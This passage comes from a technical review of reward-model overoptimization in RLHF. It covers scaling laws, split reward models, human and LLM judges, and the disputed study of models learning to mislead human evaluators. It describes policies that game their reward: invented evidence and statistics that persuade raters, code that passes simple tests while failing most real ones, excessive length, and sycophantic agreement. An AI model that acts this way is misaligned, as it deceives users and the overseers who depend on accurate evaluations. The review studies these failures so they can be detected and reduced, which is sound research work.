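$$d^*_{\text{bon}} = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}, \quad R^*_{\text{bon}} = \frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}, \qquad d^*_{\text{RL}} = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}, \quad R^*_{\text{RL}} = \beta\, e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$$

With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gain from best-of-n peaks at 1.25 when $d = 2.5$, which corresponds to choosing among about 1,400 answers. The gain falls to zero at twice that distance, but reaching it would take about 200 billion answers per prompt. Reinforcement learning has no such practical barrier, and its gain falls to zero at $e$ times its own peak distance, or about 7.4 times the KL divergence at that peak.

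The best-of-n formula passed an unusually demanding test of prediction, in the sense discussed earlier. Gao and colleagues chose the formula when they had data only up to $n = 1{,}000$. They then ran the experiment up to $n = 60{,}000$, and the formula predicted the new results well.

The gold score started to fall later when the proxy was larger. For reinforcement learning, α was nearly the same for every proxy size, while β shrank steadily as proxies grew. If α is 1, cutting β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from $d = 2.7$ to $d = 4.5$ and raises the largest gain from 1.4 to 1.8. The size of the policy made less difference. A policy with 6 billion parameters started from a higher gold score and gained less, but its peak KL divergence and the gap between its proxy and gold scores were almost the same.

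The proxy score kept rising roughly in proportion to $d$ while the gold score turned down, so a developer with only the proxy score could not have told where the gold score peaked. The table above, where the training reward model overstates the gain by a factor of two, is a mild case, because past the peak the reported gain and the real change have opposite signs.

The obvious safeguard is the KL penalty, which Stiennon and colleagues used partly to keep answers close to those the reward model had learned from. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the penalty worked like early stopping, halting the policy at a smaller KL distance. At any given distance, it raised the proxy score without improving the gold score, which widened the gap between the two. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on the settings of their training algorithm.

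### Why noise alone cannot produce the fall

Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure ceases to be a good measure once it becomes a target, covers several different mechanisms. The simplest is selection on noise, which is what the shared-error model describes. Gao and colleagues prove a version of it for a proxy that equals the gold reward plus independent noise. In the notation used here, with averages $\mu_U$ and $\mu_E$ that need not be zero,

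$$\mathbb{E}[U \mid P = p] = \mu_U + (p - \mu_U - \mu_E)\,\frac{\sigma_U^2}{\sigma_U^2+\sigma_E^2} + \varepsilon$$

The correction ε is zero if both quality and noise are normal. If the noise is not normal but stays within narrow bounds, ε is small compared with the variance of the noise. The formula divides any rise in the score between quality and noise in proportion to their variances, so if noise has nine times the variance of quality, nine-tenths of the rise is noise.

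But the remaining tenth is still an improvement. The fraction in the formula is positive however large the noise, so a higher proxy score always comes with a higher expected gold score. The gold score fell in the experiments, so either the noise had a different distribution or something other than noise contributed to the fall.

With a different distribution, average quality can fall as selection gets stronger. Suppose the reward model scores quality perfectly, except that one sampled answer in 1,000 has an odd feature that earns it ten extra points regardless of quality. If quality has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the best-scoring of 10 answers has an average quality of about 1.5, because the odd feature rarely appears. The best-scoring of 100 has an average quality of about 2.3. Among 1,000 answers, there is a 63% chance that at least one has the feature, in which case an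 answer with the feature is selected whether or not it is good. Average quality drops to about 1.4. The reward model has the same flaw at every sample size, but stronger selection is more likely to pick an answer because of it.

Gao and colleagues think most of the fall comes from answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the proxy may learn that longer is always better, and optimization will then make the policy's answers so long that this is no longer true. They had seen optimized policies give very long answers where a short one would have been better. On this reading, α includes the steady loss to noise and β reflects failures on unfamiliar answers, which would explain why β shrinks as proxies grow and generalize better. This division is plausible, but it is an interpretation of two fitted constants, and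 the experiments do not isolate the two causes. The experiments also do not cover a policy that deliberately manipulates its reward model, since the researchers considered their models too weak for that.

Training without a separate reward model does not avoid the problem. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) used DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, to train models with 1 billion to 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. Win rates against human-written summaries, as judged by GPT-4, again rose and then fell as KL divergence grew. Most runs that were allowed to move far from the starting policy did best after only a quarter of the training data. The reinforcement learning formula fitted the results well when win rates replaced gold scores, although a quadratic in $d$, the shape of the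 best-of-n curve, did about as well.

A model trained with DPO can be scored in a similar way, because its probabilities imply a score for every answer. Rafailov and colleagues checked how often this implied score ranked the preferred answer higher. For DPO and SLiC, this accuracy had little or no relation to the win rate, and for IPO, the weak relation disappeared among models of the same size. So a developer who tracked only this accuracy would have learned little about which version of the model the judge preferred.

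### Splitting the preference data

A second reward model might reveal errors that the first cannot. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) split their human comparisons into two halves and fitted a separate reward model to each. They trained policies against one model and scored them with the other. A policy that had merely exploited chance patterns in the first model's training data should score worse on the second model.

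The experiment used policies of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. Since a reward model's scores have no absolute meaning, each reward model's average score on a common set of answers was subtracted first. The scores from the reward model used for training and from the other reward model then agreed closely up to about 150,000 training samples. After that, the one used for training gave the policy a higher average score. Small reward models did worse than large ones, and policies trained against them eventually performed poorly according to a reward model with 52 billion parameters. The runs limited answers to 32 tokens, roughly a couple of sentences, which left little room for the very long answers that other researchers had seen.

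Bai and colleagues also found that their reward models were less accurate when both answers in a pair had high scores. Optimization pushes the policy towards just such answers, and few of the original comparisons included them. They therefore repeatedly collected new comparisons from their latest policies, refitted the reward model and trained again, roughly once a week. Gao and colleagues later estimated what this could achieve. If a policy covers a total distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, with a fresh reward model for each and the same constants throughout, their formula for reinforcement learning becomes

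$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d + \beta \log k)$$

The extra gain, $\beta d \log k$, offsets some of the loss represented by $\beta$, but not the steady loss to noise already in $\alpha$. The estimate also assumes that the labels define the truth, so a new round of human comparisons with the same mistakes would not correct them.

Splitting the data also fails to reveal errors that both reward models share. Bai and colleagues say that their experiments are not conclusive because the two reward models may fail on the same answers. The shared-error model illustrates how much error this could hide. Let the two errors be $E = S + E'$ and $F = S + F'$, where $S$ is the error the reward models have in common, such as from the annotators' trust in unchecked dates, and $E'$ and $F'$ are separate errors specific to each half. If $S$ has a variance of 0.8 and the separate errors each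 have a variance of 0.2, the correlation between $E$ and $F$ is 0.8. A rise of 1 in the training score then consists of 0.5 of quality, 0.4 of shared error and 0.1 of separate error. The second model's score rises by 0.9, so the developer sees the two scores diverge by only 0.1, although the training score has risen by 0.5 more than quality.

Collecting more data of the same kind makes the two scores agree more closely but doesn't remove the error they share. As the halves grow, each reward model captures the annotators' habits more exactly, and the errors specific to each model shrink towards zero. A rise of 1 in the training score then brings a rise of 1 in the second score, so the check finds no discrepancy, even though only 0.56 of the rise is quality and the other 0.44 is shared error.

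Reward models can also share errors for reasons other than wrong labels. All of Anthropic's reward models were trained first on a large body of general text and then on posts from sites such as Reddit and Stack Exchange, so two models fitted to different comparisons started with similar tendencies. Their training data also had the same gaps. In one test question about how Americans elect a president, the better answer admitted not knowing and suggested a web search, while the worse one confidently stated that there are 270 electors and that a candidate needs at least 250 votes to win. The correct figures are 538 and 270. The preference models strongly preferred the false answer. Bai and colleagues wrote that answer themselves, and they suggest that the models misjudged it because their training comparisons contained only text generated by language models. If so, a second reward model with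 the same kind of training data would probably have made the same mistake.

Pace and colleagues (2024) similarly tested policies with a preference model separate from the reward models used to train them. They trained this model, the Autorater, on human comparisons held out from the same datasets, and they also used GPT-4 as a judge. The Autorater is smaller than the reward models and was trained on different examples, but it learned from the same source of human choices.

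A reward model's score may not accurately predict even the approval it is meant to predict. Bai and colleagues converted the training scores of successive versions of a policy into predicted ratings, which were significantly higher than the ratings from crowdworkers' actual choices. Some of the difference arose because the crowdworkers' conversations with the models were unlike the stored conversations on which the reward model had produced its scores. The reward model's failures to match human preferences probably also contributed.

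### How much gain the comparisons can support

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons gave higher gold scores, and that reward models with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance, but they found no clean formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, published in September 2026, propose one. With $M$ comparisons and a policy allowed to move by a KL divergence of at most $K$, the best attainable gain grows roughly as

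$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

Their theory treats answers as independent draws from a normal distribution of gold rewards with standard deviation σ. Each prompt makes a random fraction $p$ of all answers relevant, so $p$ describes how well comparisons made for one prompt carry over to another. For any policy that uses the comparisons, they prove that the gain over the starting policy is at most

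$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

The limit from $K$ applies even to a policy with perfect knowledge. It equals the shift derived earlier for selection on a normal score, with $U$ itself as the score.

The limit from $M$ follows from a counting argument. A set of $M$ comparisons involves at most $2M$ different answers and gives no information about any others. For a new prompt, only about $2pM$ of the compared answers are relevant, and no policy can do better than choosing the highest of them. The expected maximum of $m$ normal draws grows only as $\sqrt{2\log m}$, so each further improvement requires multiplying the data. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles $\log M$ but raises the limit by only about 38% when $p = 1$. The researchers also construct datasets and policies that come within a constant factor of the bound, both with and without random noise in the labels.

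The theory implies that developers should let the budget $K$ grow in step with $\log(pM)$. A smaller budget wastes information in the comparisons, and a larger one lets the policy exploit the reward model's errors. This helps developers scale the budget, but they can't yet use it to choose a specific value, because nobody can determine $p$ from a dataset. With 300,000 comparisons, $\log(1+2pM)$ is about 13 if $p = 1$ and about 6 if $p = 0.001$.

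The formula levels off once either limit is reached, but it doesn't fall as the earlier curves do, because the proof uses an ideal reward model that gives each answer its expected gold reward given the comparisons. With such a reward model, the average training score equals the average gold score, however hard the policy optimizes. In the shared-error model, halving $P$ would have the same effect when the variances are 1, since a one-point rise in $P/2$ then predicts a one-point rise in quality. Overoptimization thus comes from discounting uncertain scores too little. The right discount depends on the size of the reward model's errors, which a developer cannot estimate without some observations of quality.

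Aouad and colleagues took 1,000 prompts from a public chatbot leaderboard, sampled 600 answers to each from a fixed policy, and had a gold judge with 70 billion parameters label 300 pairs per prompt. They then trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. They applied best-of-$n$ sampling with each proxy to 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each, and recorded the highest gold score reached at any $n$. They repeated the analysis with an idealized form of reinforcement learning that reweights the sampled answers instead of training a policy.

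For the smallest proxy and best-of-n, a straight line in $\sqrt{\log M}$ accounted for 99.2% of the variation in peak gain, compared with 80.3% for a line in $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for a line in $M$. With larger proxies, the line in $\sqrt{\log M}$ accounted for between 97% and 99%. It still accounted for about 95% to 96% when the researchers made the labels noisy, so that about a third of them differed from the noiseless ones.

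The evidence for slow growth with data is therefore strong, but the evidence for $\sqrt{\log M}$ specifically is weaker. A line in plain $\log M$ explained 99.0% of the variation, compared with 99.2% for the square root, and fitted marginally better with noisy labels and the smallest proxy. Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, $\log M$ and its square root are almost straight-line functions of each other, so ten data points are barely enough to distinguish them. For the larger proxies without noise, the researchers found a statistically significant advantage for the square root. They also enlarged the dataset by adding prompts with 300 comparisons each, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of more comparisons from that of more varied prompts.

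If the law holds, dividing 300,000 comparisons into two halves would lower $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only about 3%. A developer could train on one half, keep nearly all of the attainable gain, and use the other half to fit a second reward model that can detect overfitting.

Neither this study nor the one from 2022 measures target quality, because the gold score in both is the output of a preference model. The labels match the truth by definition, apart from any random noise the researchers add, so the experiments contain none of the shared error that comes from annotators' mistakes. Gao and colleagues name this as their main limitation, noting that their set-up does not capture a second kind of overoptimization, which arises from the gap between labels and what people actually intend. If a stronger reasoning model replaced the gold reward model, a model would still define the truth. Aouad and colleagues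 leave human preferences and actual policy training to future work.

The riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", a sample question from the 2022 experiments, illustrates the limitation. Best-of-n sampling with a small proxy selected the right answer, a sponge, from 10 candidates. It selected an answer about a tornado from 100 candidates, which the proxy scored much higher than the sponge and the gold judge scored much lower. It selected an answer about a pothole from 30,000 candidates. The gold judge scored the pothole higher than the sponge, 0.55 to 0.48.

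## What new human raters can and cannot detect

Most people who know the riddle would reject the pothole, although the gold judge scored it above the sponge. Asking people to compare a finished policy's answers can therefore reveal mistakes that a preference model would miss. How many it reveals depends on where the training reward went wrong. If all three rewards are on a common scale, the error in the training reward has two parts:

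$$R_{\text{train}} - R^* = (R_{\text{train}} - R_{\text{human}}) + (R_{\text{human}} - R^*)$$

The difference between R-train and R-human is the reward model's error in predicting what raters would choose. New comparisons can expose this error because they measure R-human directly. The difference between R-human and R* is the raters' own error, which new raters will repeat if they judge as the old ones did.

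### Catching the reward model's errors

Stiennon and colleagues tested how far they could optimize against their reward model before its scores became useless. They trained several policies against an early version of it, varying the KL penalty so that some policies stayed close to the starting point and others moved far away. Labelers then compared each policy's summaries with ones written by Reddit users. Labelers liked the summaries more after light optimization. With further optimization, they liked the summaries less than the reward model predicted, and eventually its scores were negatively correlated with their preferences, so that higher-scoring summaries were less popular. One of the policies had a KL divergence of 250 from the starting point, compared with about 10 for the best of 60,000 answers in later experiments by Gao and colleagues.

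The curve has the same shape as the one Gao and colleagues found, but here people did the judging. The labelers needed only the post and the two summaries to reveal the problem, not special expertise. They also did not need to differ from the people who had labeled the training data, because the problem was in how the reward model imitated those people's judgments.

Another test located part of that fault. Labelers made small edits to improve existing summaries, and the researchers checked how often other people and the reward models ranked the edited version higher. People did so 84.1% of the time and the larger reward model 82.8%, so the model nearly matched people on average. When the improvement made the summary shorter, however, people still ranked it higher 76.4% of the time, but the reward model did so only 62.6% of the time. This gap of about 14 points is not visible in the overall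 average, and a policy can easily change the length of its summaries.

The final policies learned to write longer summaries. When the researchers controlled for length, the larger policy's win rate against the Reddit users' summaries fell by about 5 percentage points, to about 65%. People had therefore also rewarded some of the extra length. Whether this was a mistake is debatable, since a longer summary can cover more of the post, and Stiennon and colleagues call the right balance between brevity and coverage an arbitrary decision. They had limited the problem in advance by using only posts whose original summaries were 24 to 48 tokens long.

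Summarization is a favourable case for human raters because they can check a summary's statements by rereading the original post. In a separate evaluation, labelers scored each summary's accuracy, meaning how far the post supported its statements, and the preference-trained policies did better than those trained only to imitate human summaries. The date in the Paris example is harder to check because nothing on the screen shows whether it is right.

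### InstructGPT's held-out labelers

A policy can also win by suiting the particular people who labeled its training data. This was a risk for InstructGPT because its training labelers were a small and unusual group. Ouyang and colleagues selected them with a screening test for sensitivity to the preferences of different demographic groups and skill at spotting potentially harmful answers. Held-out labelers from the same vendors took no screening test and produced no training data, but they preferred InstructGPT about as often as the training labelers did.

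The researchers also tested whether reward models could predict the choices of labelers whose data they had not been trained on. They divided the training labelers into five groups, trained reward models on the choices of four groups and tested them on the fifth, rotating the groups. The reward models predicted the choices of labelers whose data they had learned from 72.4% of the time and those of the left-out group 69.6% of the time, so having data from the same people added less than 3 points of accuracy. The lower figure is still close to the 72.6% rate at which two training labelers agreed with each other.

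Together, these results make it unlikely that InstructGPT won by learning the quirks of 40 individuals. The held-out labelers agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, more than the training labelers did, but this doesn't establish that their judgements were sound, because agreement can also rise when more people make the same mistake. In the Paris example, where 73% of annotators choose B, two random annotators agree about 61% of the time. If the unchecked date led 90% of them to choose B, they would agree 82% of the time.

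Ouyang and colleagues asked labelers to prioritize helpfulness during training, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. This makes the final comparisons somewhat more independent of the training data. But putting truthfulness first can change a verdict only if the labeler can tell which answer is true. Labelers could check this on tasks where the answer had to come from a text in the prompt, but for other factual claims they would have needed to know the subject or look it up.

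The original labelers also had to guess what the customers who wrote the prompts wanted, and new labelers must guess too. Ouyang and colleagues call the experiment preliminary and say it doesn't show how the models would perform with broader groups of users or on requests that people disagree about. The new labelers came through the same vendors to do the same kind of work. If they also followed similar instructions and spent as little time on each comparison, their agreement with the first group is weak evidence that either group was right.

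### Approval without correctness

Wen and colleagues tested whether training can raise approval of a model's answers by making people worse at judging them. They chose two tasks with answer keys so they could count how often people approved wrong answers.

The reading task used QuALITY, a dataset of questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens. Three to five people with no time limit had established the correct answer to each question. The researchers kept only the correct option and the most popular wrong one, and the policy had to pick one and argue for it. The programming task came from the APPS benchmark. Both policies were small models with about 7 billion parameters, Llama-2-7B for reading and Deepseek-Coder-7B for programming.

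Wen and colleagues trained the reading policy separately with two reward models. One learned from 8,525 human verdicts on arguments about this kind of question, which the evaluators had given without a time limit. The other learned from 38,716 general preference comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where the public votes between two models' answers. They rewarded the programming policy for passing the two easiest tests.

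The evaluators were more careful than typical crowdworkers. The researchers hired 45 readers through the freelance platform Upwork and 20 students of computer science or electronic engineering. After a trial round, they kept 35 readers and 10 students, dropping people who were careless, cheated or went along with whatever the model argued. Evaluators earned extra money for correct verdicts. Readers had three minutes per question with the passage available, and the student programmers had ten minutes and could run their own tests. Evaluators did not know whether an answer came from the policy before or after preference training, and none saw the same question twice.

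For each task, the researchers sampled 250 questions. Evaluators gave their confidence that each answer was correct, and confidence above 50% counted as approval. The false positive rate below is the share of wrong answers that evaluators approved, counting only questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Error rate before and after | False positive rate before and after |
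|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. With the task-specific reward model, evaluators were wrong more often than chance, partly because "not sure" was counted as disapproval.

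The error rate combines wrong answers that people approve with right answers that they reject. The approval rate minus the correctness rate equals wrong approvals minus wrong rejections, both measured as shares of all answers. If correctness had not changed, the programming figures would imply that wrong approvals rose by about 14 points and wrong rejections hardly changed. For reading with the task-specific reward model, wrong approvals would have risen by about 11 points and wrong rejections by about 5, which would mean that training also made right answers harder to recognize.

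The false positive rate limits how much evidence an approval can provide. Suppose an evaluator approves 70.2% of wrong answers and, at best, every right one. The likelihood ratio is then 1/0.702, or about 1.4, so approval raises the odds that an answer is right from even to about 59 to 41. At the starting policy's false positive rate of 46.7%, the ratio could have been as high as 2.1. Approval could therefore be weaker evidence of correctness for the trained policy's answers than for the starting policy's.

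Hiring more evaluators of the same kind would not necessarily help. If each evaluator independently has a 46.7% chance of approving any wrong answer, a majority of nine would approve it 42% of the time. If that chance is 70.2%, the majority would approve it 90% of the time. A majority vote reduces the effect of individual errors, but it makes a mistake more likely when most evaluators share it.

A few gullible evaluators could not have produced these results alone. Error rates rose for 71% of readers with the task-specific reward model and 76% with the Chatbot Arena one. They also rose for nine of the ten programmers, although with so few programmers this result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049). Evaluators didn't try less hard when judging the trained policy's outputs. Readers used their full three minutes in both conditions, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained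 policy's programs (558 seconds versus 540) and wrote slightly more varied tests for them.

The researchers then compared the answers from before and after training. The reading policy invented evidence in both cases, but its earlier inventions were sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant, and its later ones were more convincing. In an argument about academic publishing, the trained policy quoted invented economic statistics, which persuaded the evaluator. Before training, the policy sometimes argued for one option and then the other, which revealed that its argument was unreliable. After training, it usually stuck to one side.

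The policy trained on programming learned to write code with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators relied more on running tests than on reading the code. In one example, the starting policy's program passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests. The trained policy's program passed only 26.8%, but it passed every test the evaluator wrote. The trained policy had learned to write programs that pass simple tests, although it had never seen the evaluators' tests.

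Wen and colleagues also trained policies with the answer key as the reward and had people evaluate the answers to 160 of the questions. Correctness rose, but approval rose only slightly or even fell. On the reading task, the reward did not depend on how well the policy explained its choices, and its weak explanations left many evaluators unsure. False positives increased much less than under the flawed rewards, where approval had risen while correctness barely changed. A developer who chose between the two kinds of policy by approval alone could easily have chosen the worse one.

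### The dispute over the training set-up

The evaluators in this experiment had the passages, but the reading policy mostly did not. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and concluded that major bugs may explain much of the result. The code cut the policy's input to 482 tokens, less than a tenth of a typical passage plus its question. GPT-4o, which Chandna and colleagues used to check the shortened passages, judged that 86% to 88% of them lacked enough information to settle the question. The reward models received only the question, the options and the argument, without the passage.

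Such a policy could seldom learn to answer correctly, and its reward model could not distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. In the shared-error model, quality hardly varied with anything the policy could control, so nearly all of the gain in score had to come from error. When the critics reran the original code, they also got policies that each gave a single letter, either A or B, in about 98% of their answers.

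The critics then corrected the set-up for the Chatbot Arena reward model. They gave the full passage to both models, replaced Llama-2-7B with Llama-3.1-8B, which accepts much longer inputs, and had the policy reason before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original it had gone from about 52% to about 50%. When they kept the new model and prompts but cut the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance. But it did not fall as the reward rose, so something about the newer model or prompts had already removed part of the original effect. They lacked the computing budget to find out which.

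The original researchers replied in the forum version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*. They describe their experiment as a model organism, meaning a system that researchers build with a flaw in order to study it. They argue that the flaws were realistic because common training software truncates long inputs, and a reward model without the passage resembles a hurried person who cannot check a long document. They maintain that the deception was unintended, because they never rewarded or demonstrated deception of humans.

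The argument about hurried people has some force, since most people would need about fifteen minutes to read 5,000 tokens and the raters had three. But someone who can search the passage for a quotation has much more information than a reward model that never sees it. Chandna and colleagues also point out that the judges in the earlier work cited by the reply had other information to check arguments against. And the original paper described its set-up as a product of "standard, innocuous practices", so a reader could not have known that the policy was usually answering without seeing the passage. That description has spread. *Gaslight, Gatekeep, V1-V3* (2026), a study of flattery and manipulation in models that process images, cites the experiment as a demonstration that RLHF can make answers more convincing without making them more accurate.

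The criticism seriously weakens the reading results as evidence about how often ordinary preference training misleads people, but much less as evidence about what raters can detect. Selected, paid evaluators who had the passage approved up to 70% of the trained policy's wrong answers, and the critics did not repeat this part. The critics accept that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and doubt only that the experiment shows how strong the effect is in practice.

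Nobody has measured approval in the corrected run, but it might well have risen there too, since accuracy improved by 23 points. If it did, evaluators would have reported an increase both when training improved the answers and when it improved only the arguments, so approval alone would not distinguish the two cases. Comparing approval across the two runs would be the most useful way to decide what a high win rate means.

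The programming result is better supported because its reward came from running real tests, so it depended partly on correctness. About a third of the problem descriptions were truncated in the input, and the 384-token output limit may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. Even so, the forum version says its authors would be somewhat surprised if these problems explained most of the effect. The result still depends on ten students and one small model. A developer with the benchmark's full set of tests could also train on all of them, as Wen and colleagues did in their comparison with the answer key.

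The size of the models makes the results harder to generalize. A stronger policy gives more right answers, so it has fewer wrong ones to defend, but it may also defend them better. Wen and colleagues list other limits. They tried only two subject areas, asked only whether an answer was correct, and did not vary the evaluators' ability or time.

### Confidence, agreement and detail

Wen and colleagues cite earlier evidence that people approve flawed answers when the answers are assertive, flattering or long. For assertiveness, the source is *Human feedback is not gold standard* (2023), by Tom Hosking, Phil Blunsom and Max Bartolo. An assertive tone is a particular problem for evaluation because a rater who does not know the subject has little else to judge by. If a policy learns to state its guesses as facts, raters who mistake confidence for knowledge will think it has improved, whether or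 not they labeled the training data.

Agreement with the user has a similar effect. Mrinank Sharma and co-authors published the best-known study of sycophancy, the tendency to agree at the expense of truth, in 2023. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarizes their analysis of preference data that Anthropic had collected for its assistant. Answers that matched the user's beliefs were more likely to be preferred, and optimizing against models of these preferences sometimes sacrificed truth for agreement. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a deployed update to GPT-4o for excessive flattery.

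New raters might catch more of the bias toward agreeing with the user than of the other biases. Someone who reads another person's conversation has no opinion at stake, and may notice that the assistant is merely agreeing. This would help only when the rater doesn't share the user's belief. If the user's mistake is a common misconception, most new raters will hold it too, and an answer that repeats it will seem correct to them.

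Raters also reward signs of thoroughness. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), a three-round study of how people judge language models' answers, evaluators tended to favor dense answers with many references, even when the quality was questionable or the references were not credible or relevant. Preferring an answer that adds a date to "Paris" is a small case of the same habit, and a policy can add references as easily as dates.

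Some raters recognize that they have trouble judging accuracy. In *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (2025), data workers rated the answers of healthcare chatbots. They reported in feedback surveys that accuracy was hard to assess, even when they were asked only for a general impression, and that they felt more confident about clarity, relevance and conciseness. The researchers concluded that accuracy and safety needed a separate set of criteria for experts. An overall preference combines all these qualities in one choice, so if raters are unsure about accuracy but confident about clarity, clarity will decide more of the comparisons than intended.

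### Raters with more knowledge or care

The obvious remedy is to find raters whose judgement is closer to R*, but this may take more than recruiting people who call themselves experts. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) compares people and language models at deciding whether "they" in a text refers to one person or several. Among crowdworkers who were native English speakers, those who claimed expertise in the language were right 68.5% of the time, and those who didn't were right 69.0% of the time. Local students who spoke English as a second language were right 80.8% of the time. The paper suggests that the crowdworking platform's expertise category did not make clear that it meant linguistics.

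This task has little to do with rating chatbots, but the result shows that where raters come from can matter more than their stated qualifications. We can't tell from it what made the students better, because they differed from the crowdworkers in more than one way. Wen and colleagues more wisely tested their evaluators before keeping them, though their readers still misjudged more than 40% of the starting policy's answers.

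Ordinary raters may also lack the time or background for subtler judgements. In *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a test of whether assistants support people's control over their own decisions, 468 crowdworkers assessed 900 answers, with about five assessments per answer. Each person's scores agreed only weakly with the average of the others, with a coefficient of 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers examined cases where crowdworkers and a language model disagreed and tended to side with the model, perhaps because the crowdworkers had limited knowledge or had spent little time on each answer. But the researchers were not neutral, since they had designed the criteria that the model applied.

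By contrast, the researchers who introduced Chatbot Arena found that its public votes agreed with expert judgement, as *Similar Models, Broken Odds* notes. The two findings are compatible if most comparisons contain differences that anyone can see. An expert and a casual visitor will both reject an answer that ignores the question. They are more likely to disagree about a well-written answer with one serious error, but such cases may be too rare to lower average agreement much.

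Experts don't always agree. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) argues that their disagreements on subjective questions can reflect real differences in interpretation, so researchers should not average them away as noise. Two experienced editors may want different things from a summary, and giving them more time would not make one of them right. Experts are therefore most useful for finding errors of fact or reasoning, which one expert can demonstrate to the others. On matters of taste, replacing ordinary raters with experts could just replace one group's preferences with another's.

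Raters who agree well with experts before training can agree with them less afterwards, because optimization favours the answers on which the two groups differ. Wen and colleagues' programmers misjudged 31.3% of programs from the starting policy and 45.7% of those from the trained one. A developer who measured the programmers' error rate against the full set of tests before training, and assumed it still held afterwards, would have underestimated it by 14 percentage points. The developer needs to check raters on answers from the finished policy, including enough of the polished, confident ones that training has made more common.

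## Language models as judges of language models

Having people evaluate every new version of a policy is slow and expensive, so developers often use another language model to make the comparisons. The judge model receives a prompt, two answers and instructions about what makes an answer good, and picks the better one. The win rate is the same average as before, but taken over the judge's choices instead of the raters'. *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (Sharma, Keh and colleagues, 2024) used AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a judge compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a version of GPT-3. Arena-Hard does much the same with 500 harder questions. Some judges instead score one answer at a time.

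Judge models make some errors that have nothing to do with the policy. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) showed four judges the same pairs of answers in both orders, and the winner changed for 55.4% of pairs. A judge that picks its favourite with probability $p$ each time, regardless of order, would reverse itself on a share $2p(1-p)$ of pairs, which is at most half. One judge, Gemma, reversed itself on 78.8%, the rate expected of a judge that ignores the content and picks the first answer 88% of the time. Evaluators can use both orders and count a reversal as a tie, but they then lose any real preference the judge had on those pairs.

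Errors that depend on what an answer contains do not cancel so easily, and a judge can share them with the training signal in several ways. The judge may be the model that wrote the policy's training answers, or the one that labelled its preference comparisons. It may share a similar design and much of the same training text with one of those models because they belong to the same family, such as successive versions of GPT. Even models from competing companies learn from overlapping parts of the internet.

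Sharma and colleagues deliberately used the same model as labeler and judge. GPT-4 or Claude chose between pairs of answers, DPO trained the policy on those choices, and the same model then judged the trained policy with the same instructions. The researchers wanted to minimize the difference between the preferences used in training and in evaluation, and thought this would also reduce concerns about overoptimization. Using one model does prevent a policy from losing merely because the labeler and judge have different preferences. But, as the researchers acknowledge, the win rate then measures how well the policy follows the evaluator's preferences.

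They found that training on GPT-4's or Claude's preferences could add more than 10 percentage points to the win rate of a policy first trained to imitate GPT-3.5. Yet policies trained only to imitate GPT-4's or Claude's answers did as well or better. Since GPT-4 judged the policies trained with GPT-4, and Claude judged those trained with Claude, the policies may have given better answers or just answers in the judge's own style.

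### Preference leakage

In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how much a judge's own style can affect its verdicts. They define preference leakage as a judge scoring a model too highly because the judge is related to the model that generated the scored model's training data. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B answer the same 30,000 prompts, then trained separate copies of two small student models, Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-14B, on each set of answers. They used versions without instruction tuning so that the students would not already have learned from another model's answers. GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama then judged every pair of students.

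On AlpacaEval, GPT-4o preferred its own Mistral student to Gemini's in 55.1% of comparisons. When Gemini judged, GPT-4o's student won only 36.8%, so each teacher put its own student first. To get a preference leakage score, Li and colleagues take the win rate each student receives from its own teacher, subtract its average under the two judges, and divide by that average. They then average the results for the two students:

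$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{55.1-45.95}{45.95}+\frac{63.2-54.05}{54.05}\right) = 18.4\%$$

The two students' win rates under one judge add up to 100%, so the score simplifies to $(a-b)/\big(4m(1-m)\big)$, where $a$ is a student's win rate under its own teacher, $b$ is its win rate under the other judge, and $m$ is the average of the two. For evenly matched students, the score is $a-b$, the difference in percentage points between a student's win rates under the two judges.

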